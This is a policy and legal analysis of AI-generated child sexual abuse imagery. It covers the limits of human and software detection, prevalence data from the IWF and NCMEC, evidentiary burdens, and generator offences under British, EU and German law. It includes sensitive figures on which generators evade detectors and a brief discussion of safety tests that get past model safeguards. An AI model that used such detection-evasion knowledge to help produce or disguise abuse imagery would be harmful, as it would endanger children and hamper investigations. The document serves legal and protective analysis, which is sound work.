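To test whether synthetic images cause or prevent abuse, researchers would ideally recruit people with a sexual interest in children, give a random half of them access to the images, and compare how many in each half went on to abuse a child. Random assignment would address the problem of a common cause, since the two groups would start with similar interests and opportunities. A third group with access to recordings would show whether the older research applies to synthetic images.

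No ethics committee could approve an experiment that gave one group access to synthetic abuse images and compared it with a group without access. Supplying the images would be a crime in most countries, and if they do encourage abuse, the experiment would cause children to be abused. It would also have to be very large. Suppose 3.6 percent of the group without access committed a contact offence over eight and a half years, as in the Sentencing Commission's follow-up. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase to 4.5 percent, researchers would need about 7,500 people in each group. About 600 in each would be enough to detect a doubling, but a much smaller increase would still mean that more children were abused. Both calculations assume that researchers learn of every offence, but much abuse never comes to light.

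Comparing places with different laws avoids the ethical problem but not the others. The *Anderegg* ruling loosened federal law on private possession in three states, and a researcher could compare abuse reports there with those in neighbouring states. But generators became available everywhere at about the same time, state laws may still forbid the images, and few people will change their private behaviour because of an appeals court decision.

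Timelines from seized computers are a more practical source. They could show whether a person generated images before or after he began collecting recordings, and whether he collected fewer recordings once he had a generator. This would be the first direct test of substitution in individuals, but it would cover only people the police had caught. To study everyone else, researchers would have to ask people to admit to serious crimes, and in many places might have to report what they heard. Anonymous surveys avoid this problem, but researchers can't match a person's answers to what he does later.

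## Can real and synthetic images still be told apart?

People can no longer reliably tell the best synthetic images from photographs by eye. Detection software works well on images from some generators but no better than guessing on images from others. Courts can also use other evidence, such as a file's history and the contents of a suspect's computer, so proving that a child is real is still easier than these limits suggest. That proof will become harder if synthetic files make up more of what police seize.

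### What people can see

Researchers cannot lawfully show volunteers abuse imagery, so the experiments use ordinary faces, scenes and objects. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second clips of one person speaking. The synthetic clips came from seven recent video generators. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used still photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Its 136 participants, who had no forensic training, each judged 20 pictures, half of them synthetic.

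*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) had 1,664 people judge portraits from two generators available in 2025. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on deliberately difficult pictures. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) used more varied pictures, including portraits and posed groups.

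| Study | Material | Correct on synthetic images | Correct on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Clips of one speaker | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| Tan and colleagues | Evidence photographs | 65.4% | 64.2% |
| Pavão | Difficult pictures | 54% overall | 54% overall |
| *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | Portraits | 85% overall | 85% overall |
| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | Varied pictures | 76% | 74% |

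The spread in accuracy probably depends more on the images than on the viewers. Tan's participants caught 93 percent of the fakes from the weakest generator but only 48.5 percent from the strongest. With the most convincing video generator, Shykula's volunteers called synthetic clips fake 25.2 percent of the time and real clips fake 24.0 percent of the time, so they could not tell the two apart. An average accuracy of 65 or 85 percent is therefore a poor guide to how well jurors would do at trial, where they look at particular images that may have come from the best generator or the worst.

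Tan's participants also mistook 35.8 percent of the real pictures for fakes, including just over half of the real receipts. In a trial for possession, a court that made the same mistake could acquit someone who kept a recording of abuse. Taking longer did not help. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0 percent of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6 percent, presumably because people spent longest on the pictures they could not work out.

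Some people are better than others at telling real faces from synthetic ones. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that 283 people with exceptional face recognition outperformed 381 ordinary participants, though the faces came from an older type of generator. Knowing the person in the picture may not help. Researchers who tested celebrities' faces reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*.

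### What software can detect

Shykula and colleagues also tested nine deepfake detectors on their clips. They scored each detector by how often it rated a synthetic clip as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The detectors scored between 44.0 and 69.7 percent, compared with 75.6 to 94.3 percent on an earlier collection of altered faces.

Much of the failure came from outdated training material. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one recent generator, it scored above 93 percent on three of the four commercial generators, although it had seen none of their clips. But retraining it on clips from another generator made almost no difference on average, and using clips from a third made it worse. A police laboratory could keep a detector useful by retraining it often, but could not be sure it would work on the next generator.

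Detectors can also find traces that people cannot see. Three of the nine detectors scored between 79.5 and 83.8 percent on the generator whose clips the volunteers could not tell from real ones. An image can therefore be "indistinguishable" to an ordinary person, as the American statute requires, even when a laboratory has a fair chance of identifying it as synthetic.

General-purpose AI models err differently, by classifying synthetic pictures as real. Tan and colleagues gave their pictures to four leading models from late 2025. In 800 judgements of real photographs, the models never classified one as synthetic. But they missed more than half of the fakes, and detected only 5.9 percent of those from the strongest generator. When such a model classifies a picture as synthetic, the result is therefore good evidence for a defendant, but a classification of real is very weak evidence for prosecutors.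 The models were also less accurate when their reported confidence was higher, so a court could not use it to decide which answers to trust.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the best vision-language models now beat young adults at spotting synthetic portraits, but their confidence is still a less reliable guide to whether they are right. People had found those portraits fairly easy, so the result does not show that the models could detect the best fakes.

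### How much synthetic material there is

The IWF counts files that its analysts have examined and judged criminal under British law. In 2025 it recorded 449,298 such images, of which 4,586, about 1 percent, were AI-generated, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The share was higher for videos. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before. Its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* reports 63,682 criminal videos in total, so about 5.4 percent were AI-generated.

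In the first half of 2026 the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, compares this with 4,512 in all of 2025, slightly fewer than in the IWF's annual figures. The increase is real, but the comparison exaggerates it because 2025 was a low year for still images. Subtracting the 2025 figures from the IWF's two-year total leaves about 7,000 images for 2024. Analysts think some of the people making this material had moved from images to video.

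These figures probably miss the most convincing fakes. *'Infinite violations'* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that IWF researchers label a file as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is synthetic, or if its creator has said how AI was used. A flawless fake from an unknown maker would therefore usually be counted as a real recording. IWF analysts used to look for an over-polished style, but found in 2025 that they could no longer rely on it. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), they often recognise a fake only because they know the victim. The 1 percent is best read as a minimum for the files the IWF saw, and the IWF cannot see behind paywalls or into encrypted services.

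Children can often tell whether a picture of them is genuine. A British removal service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Both figures include any kind of editing, not just AI.

NCMEC's numbers are much larger because it counts reports from companies and the public, which may concern many files or none. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), and 1.5 million of them had some link to generative AI. But 1.1 million of those came from Amazon's AI business and contained nothing investigators could act on.

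Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how journalists and legislators mistook reports from Amazon, which had scanned its AI training data for copies of known abuse files, for evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports marked as AI-related, and by its own account none of them concerned AI-generated material. Many did not concern abuse imagery at all, because Amazon had set its scan to flag too much rather than too little. The rise in reports that Bechrakis cites therefore mostly does not reflect a rise in AI-generated imagery.

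NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down most of the remaining reports for 2025. More than 7,000 concerned people who generated or possessed AI-made abuse imagery, more than 145,000 concerned people who used AI to work on an existing abuse file, and 133,000 gave too little information to tell how anyone had used AI. NCMEC's staff labelled about 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, though they presumably missed some. Even if all the labelled files had arrived in 2025, they would have been about 0.3 percent of the 61.8 million files NCMEC received that year.

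### Searching for children who do not exist

Prosecutors in Anderegg's case worried that police would waste time on children who do not exist. The concurring judges, whose opinion LAW.co reproduces, quoted NCMEC's view that images depicting no real child still "put a strain on law enforcement resources". Neither said how many hours were lost or searches abandoned, and there seems to be no published estimate.

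Even if synthetic files are only about 1 percent of the total, they could take up a much larger share of investigators' work. Most recordings in circulation are copies of old files, which software can recognise at once. Investigators have to search for a child when a file is new and nobody knows the face, and a wholly synthetic image always looks like such a case. Suppose 99 of every 100 files are recordings and police already know 95 percent of those recordings, a figure invented for this example. About five unknown recordings and one synthetic file remain, so about one search in six would be for a child who does not exist.

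A search that begins with a synthetic image can still lead to a real victim. NCMEC says that more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse imagery were identified in 2024 and 2025, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Police therefore cannot stop looking once they know an image is synthetic. Legislators cannot remove the need for this work by banning more images. British prosecutors already do not have to prove that the child is real, but police must still find out whether a child needs help.

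### Proving that a child is real

The best proof that an image is real is a match with a known victim. Police and hotlines keep digital fingerprints of files from earlier investigations, and an officer who has met the child can testify that she exists. This evidence does not depend on how realistic generators have become. A file's age can also settle the matter, because a picture that investigators first logged in 2005 cannot have come from a modern image generator. Prosecutors can use that argument for old recordings, but not for those made in the last few years.

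However, a matching face no longer proves that a picture is a recording, because offenders have made synthetic images of known victims. The file itself has to match. A matching face may still be enough for a conviction under branch C of the federal definition.

Evidence from a suspect's devices can suggest that an image is real or that it is synthetic. An original file on a phone, with a date and place that fit a child's account, is strong evidence that the image is real. The image generator that Anderegg allegedly had on his laptop suggested that his images were synthetic. Someone who downloaded a file from a stranger may have nothing on his computer that shows where it came from, so the picture itself matters most in these cases.

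Prosecutors can then call an expert. American federal judges decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear, partly by considering the method's known error rate. That rate is hard to supply because, in *DF26*, a detector's error rate depended on which generator made the image, and nobody in court may know that. An expert could give a range, but for the detectors in that study it would run from very good to worse than guessing.

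Prosecutors can also show jurors the picture and let them judge whether it is real. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), the Tenth Circuit upheld a conviction even though the prosecution had offered no expert evidence that the children were real, because it thought jurors could still distinguish real images from virtual ones. Other federal appeals courts agreed. That rule was sensible in 2003, before convincing fakes were common, but it is much harder to defend now that ordinary people do no better than chance at telling real images from those made by the best generators.

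The "deepfake defence" is a defendant's claim that a recording is AI-made. The IWF describes it as a tactic in which people accused of abusing a child say that genuine evidence of the abuse is synthetic, but it does not name a case. Kimler made an older version of the argument and lost. The opinion in Anderegg's case mentions no acquittals on this ground, though government lawyers had good reason to cite any.

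That silence is some evidence, though not very strong, that the defence rarely works. Most American defendants plead guilty, so few juries hear the argument. Prosecutors may also drop doubtful cases without charging anyone, as Congress said they had done in the western states after 1999. To meet the condition Justice Thomas set in 2002, the government would need to count the cases it declined as well as those it lost.

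### Why the mix of images matters

Doubt about whether an image is real can grow even if detectors do not get worse. Suppose police run a detector on 10,000 seized images, and it is right 95 percent of the time on both real and synthetic images.

If 5 percent of 10,000 images are synthetic, 9,500 are real and 500 are synthetic. The detector correctly labels 9,025 of the real images as real and wrongly labels 25 of the synthetic ones as real. An image labeled real therefore has a 99.7 percent chance of being real (9,025 out of 9,050).

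If 80 percent of the 10,000 images are synthetic, only 2,000 are real. The detector labels 1,900 of them real, along with 400 of the 8,000 synthetic ones. The probability that an image with that label is real falls to 1,900 out of 2,300, or 82.6 percent. More than one in six of the images labeled real would show no real child, and most people would consider that a reasonable doubt.

In general, if *s* is the share of synthetic images, the probability is 0.95(1 − *s*) divided by 0.95(1 − *s*) + 0.05*s*. It falls to 95 percent only when half of the images are synthetic, and the IWF's shares for 2025 are far below that. Its share for videos is close to the one in the first scenario, and its share for still images would give a probability above 99.9 percent.

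A court should judge how likely a doubtful file is to be synthetic from the defendant's circumstances rather than from the worldwide mix of real and synthetic images. If a man has an image generator and thousands of its pictures on his computer, as Anderegg allegedly did, a doubtful file on it is much more likely to be synthetic than a file in an old collection of known recordings. The defence that a file is synthetic will be most believable for people who have both real and synthetic images.

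Jurors would do far worse than the detector. If they were as accurate as Tan's participants and 80 percent of the images were synthetic, only about 32 percent of the images they judged real would be real.

Prosecutors can reply that they usually have many files and need only one real image to prove possession. In the 80 percent scenario, if the detector calls three images real and its errors are independent, the chance that all three are synthetic is about one in 190. But images from the same generator tend to fool a detector in the same way, so its errors are not independent and the chance may be higher.

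### How each legal test copes

The rule that only harm to a real child counts is the hardest to apply when real and synthetic images look the same, because it treats them in opposite ways. It still works where investigators can match a file or trace a child, and IWF and NCMEC figures suggest that synthetic material is still a small share of the total. Whether the rule remains workable depends on whether that share stays small.

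Realism tests used to pick out a small and worrying class of images, because making a convincing fake took skill. In 2025 the IWF classed 4,586 illegal AI-generated images as realistic and only 81 as drawings or other non-photographic pictures. The charity may look harder for realistic material, but on those figures a realism test covers about 98 percent of the illegal AI images, so it no longer helps a judge decide which are the worst. The worst are those that show a real child or that someone has used against a real child, and this has little to do with how realistic they look.

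A realism test still exempts drawn images that show the same content as realistic ones. That made some sense when drawing a picture and faking a photograph took different skills. A generator can produce either with the same effort, yet American law includes only the realistic image in its definition of abuse imagery.

The American test is whether an ordinary viewer would think the child is real, so its result also depends on how much people trust photographs. Tan's participants, who knew some of the pictures were fake, rejected more than a third of the real ones. As people grow used to fakes, they may hesitate to conclude that the child in any picture is real, and a defendant could argue that even an excellent fake fails the test. The British wording largely avoids this problem, since a picture can look like a photograph even to someone who suspects it isn't one.

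The argument that realistic fakes make it harder to prosecute people for recordings of real abuse has become stronger since 2002. Legislators can still defend a realism test as a help to prosecutors, but they can no longer claim that it singles out the most harmful fakes.

Of the narrower rules, the identifiable-person requirement works best when real and synthetic images are hard to tell apart. If prosecutors can show that the child in a picture is real and recognisable, they do not have to know whether a camera or a computer produced it. The requirement does not, however, cover images of invented children.

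Realistic images are now easy to make, but this makes little difference to obscenity law or depiction bans, because neither depends on whether an image looks real. The old objections about private possession and teenagers' drawings remain, and sentencing raises a newer one. Judges often treat a large collection as a sign of a serious offender. But a generator can produce thousands of pictures with little effort, so the number of files is now a poor measure of how much harm someone has done or how committed he is.

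### Shifting the burden of proof

Some of these difficulties would disappear if defendants had to prove that their images were synthetic. Federal law already requires this under branch B, despite the objection that someone who merely possesses an image may not know how it was made.

That objection gets stronger as realistic synthetic images become easier to make, because a presumption is fairest when it is usually true. If 5 percent of seized images are synthetic, a court that presumes a photorealistic image is real will be right 95 percent of the time, but prosecutors will hardly need the presumption. If 80 percent are synthetic, prosecutors will need it badly, but it will be wrong for four out of five images, and defendants will have to disprove something that was probably false to begin with.

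Defenders can answer that nobody has to collect such images, and that anyone who does takes the risk of being unable to explain them. This is a good reply in Britain, where the images are illegal whether or not the child exists, but it is less convincing in the United States, where the Constitution protects some of them and the risk would fall on people acting lawfully.

A milder rule would require the defendant only to point to some evidence that an image is synthetic. Prosecutors would then have to prove that it is real. Canada's highest court treated the old defence of artistic merit this way in *Sharpe*. A defendant who generated the images himself could point to the software on his computer, which police have usually seized and can examine. The rule would stop a man with a folder of old recordings from claiming without any basis that they might be AI-generated. A person who downloaded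 a single file from a stranger might still have nothing to point to, so courts would have to set the threshold low, perhaps accepting evidence that the site he used carried mostly synthetic material. This seems the fairest available rule, though it would not help prosecutors with the hardest cases, in which the defendant has some evidence and the experts cannot agree.

### Marking where images come from

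Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained human reviewers, AI screening and provenance marking, which attaches a record of origin to a file. They mention Content Credentials, a standard under which a camera or program adds a signed statement of how it produced or edited an image. A court that could rely on such records would not have to judge an image by its appearance.

Marking abuse images as real or synthetic would require offenders to cooperate. People who film abuse do not want to certify that their recordings are genuine, and the recordings already in circulation are unmarked. Companies can build marking into their own products, but they cannot make people who run a generator at home use it. A missing mark therefore would not show whether a file is real or synthetic.

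If a mark identifying an image as synthetic helped to show in an American court that no real child was involved, some people would have a reason to leave the mark in place, which would save investigators time. But others would have a reason to put a false mark on a recording of a real child, so courts could trust only marks that were very hard to forge. Some legislators would also object to a system that in effect certified some abuse images as lawful to keep.

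Experience with simpler labels is not encouraging. Since October 2023, NCMEC's reporting form has let companies flag a file as AI-generated. By the end of 2025 they had flagged just over 11,000 files, while NCMEC's own staff had identified more than 158,000. Marking may be more useful to newspapers and insurers, who can refuse a photograph without a record of its origin, than to the police, who have to investigate whatever they find.

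## Laws against the tools that generate the images

A generator offence criminalises making, holding or supplying a tool for producing abuse imagery, even if nobody has used it. The British Parliament passed one in April 2026, and EU negotiators agreed on another in June.

Laws against image-generating tools appeal to legislators more now that people can no longer tell from an image how it was made. An expert who cannot tell whether a picture is a recording may still be able to work out what a program was built to do. One program can also produce any number of images, so stopping its sale could achieve more than seizing files one at a time.

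The offence also makes the deepfake defence risky. A defendant who says he generated the pictures himself admits that he had a generator, and if it was adapted for abuse imagery, he has confessed to another crime. He avoids this risk if he used an ordinary image program or says he downloaded synthetic pictures from a stranger.

### Section 72 of the British Act

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". This term covers any "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images or for helping to create them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

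A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers a website as well as a downloaded model. The section does not mention AI. Read literally, it would also cover a camera adapted to film children secretly, because ordinary indecent photographs also count as CSA images.

The government gives its reasons for the offence in a factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material* (2026). Offenders adapt ordinary models to produce abuse imagery and sell the adapted models to other offenders. The images were already illegal, but the adapted models were not. The IWF found a web page linking to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. This is the best evidence for the offence, because the makers of those models were using real children who had already been abused.

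The defendant has to prove any defence. The main ones are:

- He received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. This applies only to possession.
- He did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. This applies to possessing, supplying or offering it, but not to making or adapting it.
- He acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings.
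- He was working for an intelligence agency or for Ofcom, the communications regulator, and acted for the purposes of its official functions.

Internet companies have separate protection when they merely transmit a file, or when they store one for a user without knowing what it is and remove it promptly once they find out. There is no general "legitimate reason" defence, although the older offence of possessing prohibited images, in section 62, has one. An academic studying these tools would have to argue that the research helps to prevent crime.

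Company directors commit the offence personally if they consent to or connive at it. The Act also makes it easier to convict the company. According to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a company is now liable for any crime that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority.

Section 72 may not be in force yet. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of it took effect on 29 June, as DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. Under the Act's commencement rules, ministers must bring section 72 into force through separate regulations, and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland decide when their own versions begin. In August, the official text still marked all three provisions as not in force. That text may now be out of date, because other offences in the Act, on pornography showing strangulation or incest, began on 6 November,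 according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026).

### Penalties that do not match the images

A CSA image can be an indecent photograph, a pseudo-photograph or a prohibited image, a category that includes obscene drawings of invented children. The offence therefore has no realism test, and the tool's images do not have to depict a real person.

Building or selling a generator carries up to five years in prison, while making a single pseudo-photograph carries up to ten. A man who builds a generator and sells it to hundreds of people therefore faces half the maximum sentence of a customer who uses it once, though prosecutors could perhaps also charge him with assisting his customers.

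The mismatch is reversed for drawings. Making a prohibited image is not itself a crime in England and Wales, but section 72 would make it a crime to build a tool for making one, with a higher maximum sentence than for possessing the image. Parliament could have avoided this by setting a lower maximum for tools that produce only drawings.

### General-purpose models and proof of purpose

According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The wording of section 72 mostly supports this, because it covers only tools made or adapted "for use for" creating abuse imagery, and a company that builds a general image model does not build it for that purpose. But courts apply the statute rather than the factsheet, and section 72 does not specify whether creating abuse imagery must be the tool's main purpose or can be one of several.

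Purpose is easy to prove when a seller advertises a tool for making abuse imagery or names the children it can depict. It is harder to prove when a company sells an unfiltered model for adult pornography and knows that some customers use it to make abuse imagery. That knowledge does not establish that the company built the model for that use, so prosecutors would probably need messages, advertisements or design choices showing its intent.

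Under section 99 of the same Act, which targets tools for making fake intimate images of adults, the test is instead whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant had made or supplied the tool for that use. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove what he intended. He has a defence if he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The offence has been in force since 29 June, and in October the Home Office published police guidance on it, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

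A company that makes general-purpose models faces more legal risk under section 99 than under section 72, but it also knows what it can do to comply with section 99. Section 72 applies only if the company had the forbidden purpose, so it gives the company no reason to add safeguards. Oddly, section 99, which concerns adults, therefore does more to encourage safeguards than section 72, which concerns children.

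### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU is dealing with generators in two laws. The recast directive on child sexual abuse will require member states to punish people, while the AI Act regulates which systems companies may sell and use.

Jeroen Lenaers, who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, writes in *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online* (2026) that anyone who designs or distributes an AI system intended to generate abuse material will face criminal liability in every member state. The new offence also covers systems adapted for this purpose. Lenaers says the directive targets "intent and design" and leaves out general-purpose and open AI technologies. In one place he refers to an "explicit purpose". If national courts read "explicit" strictly, a seller could avoid liability by never stating what his tool was for.

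*The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) summarises the Act's two new prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One bans systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The other bans systems that generate or manipulate child pornography, the term EU law still uses. This second ban requires neither realism nor an identifiable person, but it allows for national defences, such as those for medical or scientific work.

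The tests suit different harms. An adult can consent to a sexual image, so the ban on intimate images has to depend on who is shown and whether that person agreed. The ban on child material applies regardless of consent and whether or not there is an identifiable victim.

Realism may still matter for child material. "Child pornography" seems likely to have the same meaning here as in the 2011 directive, whose definition includes the phrase "realistic images". If so, a tool that produced only obvious cartoons would probably fall outside the ban.

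Neither ban covers every system that could possibly produce such images. Radel-Cormann describes three conditions that bring a system within them:

- **Intended purpose.** The provider means the system to generate the material, as when someone sells it for that use.
- **Foreseeable output.** The system's design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification. A general image model that repeatedly produced it in response to ordinary requests would qualify.
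- **Missing safeguards.** The system lacks adequate measures to prevent the material reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A business that merely uses a system breaks the rules only if it does so for the purpose of generating the material.

Radel-Cormann's summary leaves unclear whether missing safeguards are a separate ground for the ban or an extra condition attached to foreseeable output. The two readings often lead to the same result, because users can often keep reproducing the forbidden output when a model has no safeguards but not when its safeguards work reliably. On either reading, a provider of a general-purpose model can break the AI Act without wanting anybody to make abuse imagery, which is not true of section 72 or of the directive as Lenaers describes it.

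### When a German provider is liable for its users

A prosecutor may not need an offence aimed at image generators if ordinary criminal law already covers people who help others commit crimes. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately applied German law to invented scenarios, then resolved their differences together with the computer scientists on the team.

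In their basic scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and deliberately generates a realistic image. The user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting if he acted with intent, but not if he was only careless. Under German law, he can have the necessary intent without wanting the result, if he recognises the risk and accepts it. Only individuals can be criminally liable, so a company's legal representative would be charged rather than the company.

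The analysis treats safeguards as the most important evidence of whether a provider accepted the risk. If they are state of the art and reduce the risk to a tolerable level, aiding and abetting is unlikely. If they are missing or outdated, a court may infer that the provider accepted the risk. Expertise also counts against a provider, because an experienced developer can hardly claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse the model.

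Forbidding abuse imagery in the terms of use does not protect the provider, and may even help to prove that the provider foresaw the misuse. Omitting the clause is unlikely to help, because the risk is now so well known that a provider could hardly claim to be unaware of it.

A provider that runs the model as an online service has more control and more knowledge. If it stores users' images, it is not liable for storing illegal ones until it actually knows about them, and then it must remove them without delay. If it knowingly sells data that contains abuse imagery, it can be treated as a main offender in distributing it. Moving abroad may not help, because German law allows prosecutors to pursue these offences even when they are committed abroad and involve no Germans.

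Aiding and abetting also requires a main offence. In Germany, it is lawful for a user to make a photorealistic image of an invented 15-year-old and keep it private, so the provider of the tool would apparently not have assisted a crime.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues know of no pending criminal case against a provider, and other German lawyers might read the law differently. But there is precedent for an unexpected conviction. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had used the company's internet service to reach abuse imagery. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

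### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and change it. The developer then cannot monitor what users do with the model or withdraw it from those who already have it.

Under section 72, an ordinary open model is not a CSA image-generator when its developer publishes it, but it can become one when somebody adapts it. This rightly puts the blame on the person who adapts it. The German analysis similarly places liability mainly on whoever last modified the model, though it does not entirely rule out charging the original developer.

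The German rule on timing is much harder on open models than on hosted ones. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that safeguards must be state of the art when the user gains access, which for a downloadable model means the moment of download. A researcher who put a well-protected model in a permanent archive in 2024 could therefore be at risk when a stranger downloads it in 2028, even though the archive does not allow changes. For this reason, they recommend hosted services over downloads, along with staged releases and archives that can remove a model. It would be fairer to judge researchers by what they knew at publication, plus any later warning they could act on.

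Under the AI Act, the outcome depends on how much modification counts as "significant". If a small change is enough to make an open model produce abuse imagery, a regulator could argue that the output was foreseeable from the start. It could then be unlawful for the developer to offer the model in Europe, even if the developer had no criminal purpose.

### Safety tests that could break the law

A developer that has to prevent abuse imagery needs to test its safeguards, but a test that gets past them may produce an illegal image. In a letter to Lord Davies (2025), the British minister Lord Hanson wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when running such tests, and that developers could not tell when safeguards failed. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the same warning in the House of Lords, that testers could be prosecuted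 for images they created.

Sections 111 and 112 of the Act let the government create defences for people it authorises to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material or was built to do so. The defences can cover both the images and possession of a generator. The government can also charge fees and set conditions, and can make it an offence to break them.

The power to create these defences came into force on 29 June 2026, but testers are not protected until ministers make regulations and then authorise them. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations under the procedure named in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. Strict control is reasonable, since an open defence would give offenders an easy excuse. But fees and conditions that a large company can manage may exclude a university group, and independent researchers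 often find faults that a developer has missed.

The EU's AI Act requires safeguards that work reliably, but whether it is legal to test them may depend on each country's legal defences. A test that a company needs permission to run in one country could be forbidden in another.

### What the offence borrows from older law

A generator offence still requires a theory of harm, because banning the tool is hard to justify unless banning the images can be justified. Burglars' tools are illegal to carry only because burglary is wrong, and a generator is likewise dangerous only because of the images somebody might make with it.

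The reach of the offence depends heavily on the definition it borrows. Scotland's version covers photographs and pseudo-photographs but not prohibited images. Once both versions are in force, a program built to produce only obscene cartoons of invented children will be illegal in England but not in Scotland.

The table shows which laws would cover a tool built to produce only one kind of image from the earlier test cases. The last column assumes that the AI Act uses the 2011 definition.

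| The tool produces only | England and Wales, section 72 | Scottish version | AI Act, intimate images | AI Act, child material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: convincing alterations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: crude alterations | Yes, if obscene | Doubtful | No | Arguable |
| D: photorealistic images of no real child | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| E: drawings of no real child | Yes, if obscene | No | No | Probably not |

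Some tools do harm even if nobody generates an image with them. Someone who trains a model on recordings of a child's abuse so that it can depict her has already used her, and selling the model spreads that use to strangers. This is a good reason to punish making and supplying such a model even before anyone runs it. But section 72 applies equally to tools made without any picture of a real child.

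Tools of that kind are further removed from harm to a child than images are, because someone must use the tool and then a viewer, groomer or blackmailer must act on the result. Supplying them is still serious because one seller can equip many people. Possessing an unused generator is the hardest act to justify punishing, particularly with the same five-year maximum as possessing a photorealistic image.

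### The constitutional doubt in the United States

An American law modeled on section 72 would conflict with the 2002 ruling, because it would ban tools for making images that are protected speech. The government could reply that the same tools also produce unlawful images, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in that case. A developer might also argue that publishing software is a form of expression.

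Obscenity law would give prosecutors more room to bring charges over image generators. The *Anderegg* ruling protects a person who keeps obscene synthetic images at home, and it would be strange to imprison him for keeping the program that made them. But the production charge against Anderegg survived, so prosecutors could describe a generator as equipment for a crime that the courts still recognise. Neither argument is clearly stronger, and the answer may depend on whether the Supreme Court extends the right to keep such images to cover making them.

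A narrower law that banned only tools built to depict particular real children would have a better chance in court. Federal appeals courts have upheld punishment for altered images of identifiable children, though for different reasons, and the ban could rely on the same injury to the children depicted. It would cover the models of the 128 victims that the British government cited.

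## Intimate deepfakes of adults

An intimate deepfake is a synthetic sexual image or video of a real person who did not agree to it. Most of the people shown are women. *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (Benn, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which 96 percent of deepfakes were pornographic, and 99 percent of those used women's faces.

Sexual images of adults are usually lawful if the people in them consent, and a photorealistic picture of an invented adult wrongs no particular person. A ban on intimate deepfakes therefore depends on the image showing a real person. Of the five test cases, only B (the convincing alteration) and C (the crude one) have adult counterparts under these laws.

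The US Congress and many states test whether an intimate deepfake looks real, as well as whether the person in it is recognisable. The realism test is harder to explain here than with abuse imagery, because prosecutors know who the victim is and can easily prove that she exists.

### The Take It Down Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a U.S. federal crime to publish a "digital forgery" online. A digital forgery is an intimate picture of an identifiable individual, created or altered by technological means. A reasonable person viewing the picture as a whole must find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of that individual.

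If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published the forgery and that four further conditions hold:

- The victim did not consent to publication. Agreeing to the picture's creation does not count.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting.
- What it depicts is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant meant the publication to cause harm, or it did cause harm, which may be psychological, financial or reputational.

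Publishing a forged intimate picture of an adult carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison, the same as publishing a real one. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, compared with two years for threatening to publish a real picture. Making a forgery and keeping it is not an offence under the Act.

The second condition fits a leaked photograph better than a forgery, because a person cannot have exposed an act that never took place. But if a forger changed only the act in a performer's commercial footage, his lawyer could argue that she had already exposed much of what the forgery depicts.

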